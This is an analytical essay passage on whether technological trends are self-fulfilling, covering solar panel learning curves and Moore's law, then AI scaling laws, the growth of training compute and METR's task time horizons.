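These results are a serious problem for the strong reading of MacKenzie's claim, that there would be no trend without a shared expectation. Most of the 53 technologies were chemicals, and many of those records end by 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published them in a book. Managers may well have expected their own costs to fall, but there is no sign that whole industries agreed on a rate and worked to meet it, as chipmakers later did.

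Nuclear power poses a different problem for MacKenzie's argument. People with money and influence expected nuclear electricity to be cheap, but its cost rose by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### How a curve can form without a plan

McNerney and colleagues propose an explanation of learning curves that doesn't require anyone to know the curve exists. In their model, a product has many parts, and someone tries a new version of one chosen at random. The new version also raises or lowers the cost of the parts connected to it. It is kept if the total cost of the part and those connected to it falls, and discarded otherwise.

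In the simplest case, the technology has one part, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls, from one attempt in ten when the part costs 0.1 to one in a hundred when it costs 0.01. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), which has nearly the same form as Wright's law.

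Connections between parts slow this down, because a change that makes one part cheaper may make its neighbours dearer. If each change affects *d* parts, including the one picked, then

*α* = 1/(*γd*),

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. When *γd* is 1, the cost halves with each doubling of attempts. When it is 3, the cost falls by about 20 percent, the typical figure for real industries. The total number of parts makes no difference to the long-run rate. In real designs some parts have more connections than others, and the parts that are hardest to improve become bottlenecks. If one bottleneck accounts for most of the cost, progress comes in occasional large jumps. If the cost is spread over many similar parts, it is smooth.

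This model is probably the best argument against treating a smooth trend as evidence of coordination, since random tinkering can produce one. It also gives the determinist some support, because a product's design influences how fast it can improve. But the model is deliberately simple, and its fit to the typical figure does not show that real firms work this way.

In the model, cost also depends on the number of attempts rather than on time. When *γd* is 3, the total number of attempts must grow eightfold to halve the cost. To keep halving the cost every decade, people would have to increase that total eightfold each decade. Someone has to pay McNerney's tinkerers to make these attempts, even though they need no forecast. Moore's law shows the same problem in practice, since the number of researchers behind it rose eighteenfold.

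### The price of solar panels

The price of solar panels has fallen by a factor of more than 20,000 since the 1950s. In 1956, enough solar cells to produce one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price was $0.82. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, or ITRPV (2026), puts it at about $0.09 at the end of 2025, and calculates that since 1976 the price has fallen by 26 percent each time the total shipped has doubled. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, get nearly the same figure, 26.7 percent.

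The solar industry has a roadmap, but the 2026 edition was only the seventeenth, while price records go back half a century. Governments set their own targets, such as the US Department of Energy's goal of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. But for more than thirty years the panel industry had no published schedule like the one chipmakers used in the 1990s. Its roadmap now discusses what manufacturers must do to maintain the learning rate, so the industry now uses the curve for planning.

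Annual solar installations have grown even faster than the price has fallen. According to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, from the International Energy Agency's solar power programme (IEA PVPS), the world installed 17 gigawatts (billions of watts) in 2010 and about 698 in 2025. The total installed is now close to 3,000 gigawatts.

### Who paid for the volume

Manufacturers had shipped a total of 3.1 gigawatts of panels by the end of 2003 and 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which is ten doublings in 22 years. At 26 percent per doubling, the price falls by 95 percent. The learning curve doesn't determine how many doublings happen. If buyers had wanted only enough panels for three, the same curve would have cut the price by 59 percent.

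For much of this period, solar electricity cost more than electricity from coal or gas, so buyers needed an incentive. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, identifies Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 as the trigger for demand. The law guaranteed a price for solar electricity, which made selling panels a viable business. Most of the volume later came from China, which accounted for around 60 percent of the capacity installed in 2025 and, according to Kaizuka (2026), about 80 percent of production.

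Belief in the trend may have affected solar prices through subsidies. McNerney and colleagues mention that governments have used learning curves to forecast costs. A government that subsidizes panels because it expects larger volumes to make them cheap helps fulfil its own expectation. But governments also subsidized solar power to cut emissions and create jobs, and the extra volume would have made panels cheaper whatever the motive.

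Chinese firms built far more factories than they needed. By the end of 2025, factories worldwide could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year, roughly twice what customers bought. Prices in China had fallen by more than 60 percent since early 2023, and manufacturers had lost nearly $5 billion since early 2024. Some of the recent fall in price therefore came from losses borne by the manufacturers' owners rather than from lower production costs.

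Shipments in 2025 raised the cumulative total by 29 percent, which, according to the learning curve, should have lowered the price by about 10 percent. Instead the price rose by about 9 percent. ITRPV attributes this mainly to China's decision to stop the building of more surplus factories. Willis (2026) reported in *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing* that eight Chinese makers of polysilicon, the panels' main raw material, promised in August 2026 to act together on pricing. pv magazine reported a forecast that Chinese panels would sell for about $0.12 a watt in the second half of 2026, partly because China was ending a tax rebate on exports.

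The recovery has been weak, though. Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) found that at the end of September the export price of standard Chinese panels was still below its early July level, because foreign buyers would not pay more. Producers and officials can interrupt a price trend, but two years of higher prices would not show that the underlying cost has stopped falling.

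### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of solar power's growth were too low for years, which we would not expect if belief in the trend had been driving that growth. In the 2000s and 2010s, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. China reached its 2030 target for solar and wind capacity in 2024.

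Even people who took the trend seriously underestimated how much prices would fall. Farmer and Lafond predicted that panels would keep getting about 10 percent cheaper each year after 2013, which implies a 2025 price of roughly $0.34 a watt in 2025 dollars, nearly four times the actual price of $0.09. By their formula, a 12-year forecast could be off by a factor of about five in either direction, so the actual price was within their range. But a range of $0.07 to about $1.75 would not be much help to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

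These underestimates are good evidence against the idea that a shared public forecast drove solar power's progress, but weaker evidence about what investors expected. An official in Paris could draw up an energy scenario without buying any equipment, whereas a manufacturer who doubled a factory's capacity clearly expected to sell the panels. The Chinese firms' losses suggest that, by 2024, investors had expected too much growth.

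Forecasts have also caught up with actual installations. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that forecasts for 2025 ranged from 630 to 706 gigawatts, and the result was about 697. The trade body SolarPower Europe's central forecast for 2026 is 612 gigawatts, down from the 664 it counted in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*. Cumulative production would still grow by about a fifth, so panels should keep getting cheaper if the learning curve holds, even with fewer installations that year.

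### Computing before Moore's law

Kevin Kelly applies a similar argument to computers in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his site The Technium. He accepts that chipmakers came to use Moore's law as a target, but points out that many such curves began before anyone could have been following them. Hard disks were improving exponentially from 1956, about half a century before anyone called the trend a law. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for the curves.

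Kelly's main example comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in each period since 1900. The number grew exponentially through five kinds of machine, from electromechanical calculators to microchips. Nobody in 1900 was trying to meet this trend. Kelly concludes that it must come partly from the materials themselves. As components get smaller, they get faster and cheaper and use less energy, and he thinks any civilization that discovered microchips would find this out.

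Walden Rhines, a former chip-software executive, reaches a similar conclusion from the learning curve. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (Van Gerven, 2023) describes Rhines's graph of the cost of a switch against the total number of switches ever made. On logarithmic scales, the points lie on a straight line from vacuum tubes through single transistors to chips. Rhines considers Moore's law one stretch of this line and expects the line to continue after Moore's law ends.

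In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, Paul Ceruzzi (2005) challenged his fellow historians, most of whom reject determinism. He argued that chips had improved at much the same pace for forty years, despite great changes in politics and business, and that this looks like a technology developing by its own logic. Misa (2019) prefers a middle position, that an era's economic and political structures favour some technologies over others.

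Ceruzzi's argument is hard to dismiss about the direction of change, since no government or market seems to have wanted chips with fewer components. It is less convincing about the pace, which changed several times and which the industry maintained only by hiring more and more researchers.

Kelly himself gives some of the best evidence on this point. IBM held patents on hard disks and increased their density by about 25 percent a year until rivals threatened it. Around 1990 its managers ordered increases of 60 percent a year, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100 percent. In American telecommunications, the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before deregulation in about 1993 and every 12 months afterwards. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that space launch costs follow Wright's law closely, but with faster learning since about 2010. Kelly concludes that the trend is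 inevitable, though not its slope, and he and MacKenzie hardly disagree about the slope.

In his essay, Kelly also asked why, if belief was enough, solar panels were not improving exponentially when so many investors wanted them to. In fact, they had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year since 1980. This removes his example of belief failing but supports his other argument, because solar panels were another exponential trend, which even Kelly, an enthusiast for such trends, had missed.

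### How people choose smooth curves

A collection of regular trends is weaker evidence if the collector was looking for regularity. Kelly says he searched for examples of exponential progress, and he admits that most technical progress is not exponential. Car engines, electric motors and the hardness of steel have all improved, but not exponentially.

The statistical studies are more careful, but their samples also favour successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues took every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of prices and production, and products that failed early seldom leave such records. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, but they judged this from the whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. They say their main results hardly change when they include or leave out different data, so the selection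 probably doesn't explain the accuracy of their error formula. It does matter for estimating how common steady improvement is. One in five of their original technologies did not clearly improve, including petrol, maize and onshore gas pipelines, and the price of coal has shown no overall trend in 150 years.

The choice of measure can also make a trend look smoother. Kelly writes that in 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft and found that the curve would reach the speed of a satellite in about four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, as the curve had suggested. But Sputnik went up on a rocket, so the curve continued only because the measure had changed from aircraft to anything that flies. Airliners stopped getting faster a few years later. Kurzweil's line joins five technologies in the same way, and someone had to choose calculations per dollar as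 the measure in retrospect.

Another weakness of Rhines's graph is that its two axes are linked. Suppose a factory makes the same number of chips every year at the same total cost, and each year's chips hold twice as many transistors as the last. The total number of transistors ever made then roughly doubles each year while the cost per transistor halves, so the graph shows a perfect learning curve. The curve would be the same whether the improvement came from practice, a roadmap or a source outside the industry.

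### Which part of the claim survives

These objections weaken the case for a universal law of progress, but the strong reading of MacKenzie's claim, that regular improvement requires a shared forecast, is still false. Polystyrene and solar panels became cheaper for decades without an agreed pace, and computing improved for sixty years before Moore wrote his article.

The weak reading remains plausible for some industries. A plastics maker could cut its costs without waiting for anyone else, while a chipmaker needed new machines from dozens of suppliers at about the same time. An agreed date is much more useful to the chipmaker, and the best evidence that a forecast changed the pace of improvement also comes from chipmaking.

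MacKenzie's claim that trajectories have no momentum of their own holds up in this comparison. Each of these trends continued only because people kept making the product or trying to improve it, and on a learning curve they have to make more each time to get the same percentage gain. Ordinary customers paid for this in the case of polystyrene, while electricity users, taxpayers and, lately, the shareholders of Chinese manufacturers paid for it in the case of solar panels.

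## AI scaling laws: how model error falls with computation

A learning curve relates the cost of a solar panel to the number of panels already made. An AI scaling law similarly relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amounts of training data and computation used to train it. Companies want such formulas because mistakes are expensive. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) cites estimates that a single training run for a leading model costs from hundreds of millions to a billion dollars.

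### Training, loss and training compute

A language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

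The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because a writer can usually continue a sentence in more than one way.

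Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts, and about four more when the computer works out the adjustments. A model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens therefore needs about

*C* = 6*ND*

operations.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how loss depends on model size, data and compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and they trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. Loss fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of an input lowered it by the same percentage. It was proportional to *N*^(−0.076) when only model size (*N*) limited it, to *D*^(−0.095) when only data (*D*) did, and to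 *C*^(−0.050) when the team made the best use of a fixed amount of compute (*C*).

The relation between loss and compute held over a 100-million-fold range of compute. The exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

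Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories built their models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

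Another DeepMind team found that this was the wrong way to divide the budget, and that model size and training data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at each of nine levels and varied the model's size. At each level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text. Two other methods of estimation also showed that size and data should grow about equally.

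They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which determines how large each adjustment is and should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so losses measured partway through a run made short training look worse than it was. They had also mostly used much smaller models.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla's training method also had other small improvements, so the new division of the budget may not explain the whole gain. But a smaller comparison between two models with the same design gave the same result.

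This episode is good evidence that scaling laws are not purely self-fulfilling. For about two years, some of the best-funded laboratories followed the 2020 advice. Their shared belief influenced what they built, but it could not make an oversized model predict text better than a smaller one trained on more data.

### Working through the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

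*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. The other terms are the extra loss from having only *N* parameters and only *D* tokens. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

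A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, taking the geometric mean across tokens. With ten times the compute, split equally between model size and training data, the model would have about 220 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts that its loss would then be 1.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 15.5 percent. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Model size contributes only 0.05 of that loss and limited data contributes 0.25, so making Gopher larger would have helped very little.

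The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the position and colour of each point in one of the original figures. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. They were too narrow because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as a member of that team confirmed. The original paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raised the data term by about 13 percent.

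| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss of a model like Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The two versions nearly agree about Chinchilla, but as compute grows, the gap between them widens toward 0.13, the difference between their floors. They also differ on the best model size for a given amount of compute. If *C* = 6*ND* is fixed, the loss is lowest when *a* times the size term equals *b* times the data term. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. The corrected constants make both about 0.028, so Chinchilla was almost exactly the right size. The corrected fit also agrees with the original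 team's two other methods and with the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Forecasts made before the result

As with Moore's law, the fair test is a forecast made in advance. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own computer code shortly after training began, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The forecast was very accurate. In the graph, *C* ranges over about ten orders of magnitude, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

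A company might not publish a forecast that failed, so forecasts made public before the result are stronger evidence. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, registered its forecast beforehand. Its model card, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, reports that the team predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 percent, with 1/300 of the compute used to train it.

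The same kind of law holds for data other than human writing. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions and then trained five larger ones. The losses of all five were within 1 percent of the predicted values, and differed from them by 0.26 percent on average.

Small percentage differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At Chinchilla's scale, and with the original constants, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 70 percent more compute. An error of 0.2 percent in the loss is equivalent to about 11 percent more compute, which is still very good for a forecast so far ahead.

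### Why loss falls as a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature regardless of what its molecules are doing. Physicists have a theory that explains the gas law, but Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had none to explain their results. Researchers have since proposed several, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes two of the main ideas.

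One possible explanation for how error falls with model size depends on the number of dimensions in the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. Suppose a model divides the space of possible inputs into *K* cells and gives one answer for each cell. In *d* dimensions, the width of a cell is proportional to *K*^(−1/*d*), and for a reasonably smooth problem the error is roughly proportional to that width. Halving the error then requires 2^*d* times as many cells, which is four times as many in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. If the number of cells grows with the number of parameters, error falls as a power of model size, and falls slowly when the data have many dimensions.

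The other idea concerns rare facts and patterns. A model learns common ones early and can learn a rare one only after an example turns up. Rank the patterns from common to rare, and suppose that the pattern of rank *r* appears with a probability proportional to 1/*r*^*z* and reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/*r*^*w*. After *D* examples, the model has probably met the patterns up to a rank proportional to *D*^(1/*z*). The loss from those it hasn't met is proportional to

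*D*^(−(*w* − 1)/*z*).

If *z* and *w* are both 1.5, the exponent is one-third, so eight times as much data halves the remaining error. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a related, exactly solvable model in which the loss follows a power law because the variation in the data does.

According to these theories, the slope depends largely on the data and on the problem of learning from them. That would explain why no committee had to agree on it, and why it appears in particle physics as well as in text. The theories explain the shape of the curve better than its exact slope, because researchers have to supply the number of dimensions or the rarity of the patterns. They also rely on strong simplifications, such as assuming that a model learns a pattern perfectly from one example.

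The power law can't hold everywhere. With almost no data, a model does no better than a best guess, and even unlimited data cannot bring its error below the floor. Zhao and Ren describe the power law as holding between these two extremes. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formula had to fail at some point because it had no floor. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. The central estimate is only about 1.5 times the compute Chinchilla used.

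### What depends on people's choices

Researchers choose the formula's inputs and which loss to measure, so the constants describe a particular way of building models. The floor of 1.69 applies to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Zhao and Ren note that changing the data or the training method can alter both the floor and the slope. Better data can also change the best balance between model size and the amount of data.

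A model's measured loss also depends on which text it is tested on. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes 255 models trained to compare progress on different kinds of text, including regional varieties of English. With more training computation, the models improved faster on some kinds than on others. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly while a model improves little on the text a particular user cares about.

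A scaling law also assumes competent training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that researchers can predict the loss of a well-tuned model better than they can predict what happens at every setting. OpenAI likewise applies the law to "properly-trained" models. If people applied that condition loosely, no result could count against the law, because they could call any run that missed the curve badly trained. Foss made the same complaint about performativity, and the best answer in both cases is to register forecasts in advance.

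Institutions play a small part in this trend. OpenAI's engineers worked hard to make their training software behave predictably at every scale, and they compared GPT-4 with the forecast partly to check that the run was going well. They used the curve as a standard of good work, much as designers used the expected speed of a new supercomputer. If a model does worse than the curve, engineers can look for a fault and repair it. They may improve the curve itself by inventing a better method, but not simply by agreeing on a better one.

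Training methods can matter more than scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was initially trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods, and such differences make a scaling law fitted to one company's models a poor guide to another's.

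Researchers also choose which parameters to count and which runs to include. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary because this gave cleaner curves. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with very high losses. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the fitted law depends on the range of compute and the training runs that researchers use.

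These choices matter most when the curve bends. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results, so forecasts based on the smallest models differed from those based on the largest. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalyzes those results by fitting a power law and a slightly curved formula to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then comparing the forecasts with 24 larger models. The power law's forecasts were off by 1.34 percent on average, and the curved formula's by 0.79 percent.

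*Skaling* (2026) reports larger errors for the 2022 formula on a different set of runs. When refitted to the low-compute runs, the formula mispredicted the loss of the high-compute runs by about 2.3 percent on average, and by 3.47 percent when the balance of model size and training data was near optimal. At Chinchilla's scale, a 3.47 percent difference in loss is equivalent to about an eightfold difference in compute. A revised formula reduced the average error to 0.60 percent, so the 2022 formula is an approximation that can be improved. The smooth fall in loss as compute rises seems more robust, since the better formulas also show it.

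The laws for repeated data are less exact. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for models that see the same text, or paraphrases of it, many times. When fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, the formula predicted the losses of models up to 20 times as large with a typical error of about 8 percent. That is accurate enough to show the direction of improvement, but not to plan an expensive run.

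The best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data also depends on how much the model will be used. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but companies also pay each time someone uses the model. By the corrected constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much data. Training it would take about 30 percent more compute, but running it would cost about half as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for this reason, developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

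### Loss and useful ability

Customers want a model that writes working code or answers questions correctly, and loss is only a rough guide to how well it does that. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will answer about 1 percent of the questions correctly. At 90 percent a step it will answer 12 percent correctly, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. Gradual improvement in the steps can therefore produce almost no change in the share of correct final answers, then a rapid rise.

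In small models, scores on some tests stay close to chance even while the probabilities that the models give to correct answers improve. The Marin team therefore predicted test results in two stages. They first forecast these probabilities, which improve smoothly, and then converted them into scores. Some tasks may also have real thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on some tasks begins to improve only after the loss falls below a certain level.

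Forecasts of models' abilities have had some success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that forecasts on one benchmark were useful only when the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. By comparison, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss using models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

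*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

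Some of this irregularity probably came from the experiments rather than the models. Lourie and colleagues found that one question-answering task behaved erratically in one study and followed a clean curve in another. A second task showed no trend in a study whose models had very similar losses, but showed one when the losses varied more. Loss also predicts ability better when researchers keep the training text the same. Even so, anyone forecasting a particular ability has to check that ability directly instead of inferring it from the loss.

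The laws above also cover only a model's initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more compute at this stage still makes models more capable, but that improvements increasingly come from later techniques. These include further training on particular tasks and letting a model do more computation before it answers. Researchers have found regular patterns with these techniques too, but have not agreed on a formula.

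### A formula without dates

If people always divide the compute in the best way, the 2022 formula reduces to

*L* = *E* + *K* × *C*^(−0.154),

where *K* is a constant. The exponent is larger than the 0.050 of 2020 because it applies only to the loss above the floor. In the notation of the bakery example, this is *f*, the conditional regularity, and *C* is the input that people supply. There is no *t* in the formula. It gives the loss for a certain amount of compute, and gives the same answer whether somebody uses that compute next year, in 2040 or never.

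To predict the rate of progress, a forecaster also has to assume how quickly people will increase compute. If they increase the compute of the largest training run tenfold every year, the loss above the floor falls by 30 percent a year. If they double it every year, the fall is 10 percent a year. If they keep it the same, the loss stops falling unless they find better methods or data, though the formula remains just as accurate.

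The exponent implies that each halving of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute by the original constants, or about 50 times by the corrected ones. A steady trend would therefore depend on rapidly growing compute, as Moore's law has depended on a rapidly growing number of researchers.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, adds time to the formula. He assumes that the energy available each year stays constant while engineers keep finding ways to get more computation from it. With a lower exponent of 0.063, his equation implies that the loss above the floor would fall by about a quarter in ten years if efficiency doubled every two years, and by about 14 percent if efficiency did not improve. The timing therefore depends on the assumed doubling rate, which Lu compares to Moore's law. He regards Moore's law as an expectation that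 organized an industry, but notes that AI has no single agreed pace.

A scaling law can still influence whether people buy the compute. In 2023 the AI researcher Sam Bowman called such precise prediction "a powerful tool for driving investment" (quoted in Willison, 2023). It lets research teams propose a very expensive project with reasonable confidence in the result. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory had to guess what its suppliers would do, but a laboratory with enough processors and data can estimate the loss of its next model from its own small experiments. The laboratory still has to decide whether the lower loss will be worth the price, which the scaling law doesn't predict.

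## The growth of AI computing as a shared commitment

The scaling formulas predict a model's loss for a given amount of compute, but they don't explain why companies keep increasing that amount. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. By the 2022 formula, that growth lowers the loss above the floor by about 22 percent a year.

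### How fast AI computing is growing

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies, 2023–2026 | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
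| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

The figure for training compute is the least certain. In mid-2026 the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 had been released a year earlier, and if the trend had continued, the largest run by mid-2026 would have used about five times as much compute. A run that large may have taken place without Epoch AI knowing, because companies now publish so little that it has few figures from after early 2025.

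The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would reach the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have only 3.7 million by then, so the trend will slow unless someone builds a larger site.

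Spending has grown less evenly than computing power. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows investment by the largest cloud companies rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, with a slight dip in 2023. Amazon's finance chief told investors in October 2025 that the company was investing roughly $125 billion that year, CIO Dive reported. The company planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, according to *Hyperscalers Plan $700B Data Center Spending Surge in 2026* (2026).

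### METR's time horizons

All of these trends measure what companies put in. The best-known measure of what they get out comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a task and uses their time as a measure of its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers run each model several times on every task and fit a curve to the results, roughly of the form

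*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person the time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *k* were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour ones. The horizon is not the time the model itself spends, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

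*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

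The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but an error as large as the differences between individual testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks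 had changed.

METR's tasks also suit the models, because most are self-contained software problems that a program can mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the work that OpenAI and Google give models internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had warned that horizons would vary enormously between kinds of work, so this gap is not surprising. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that slower growth lasted, it would count more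 heavily against the extrapolations than the gap does, but four months is a short record.

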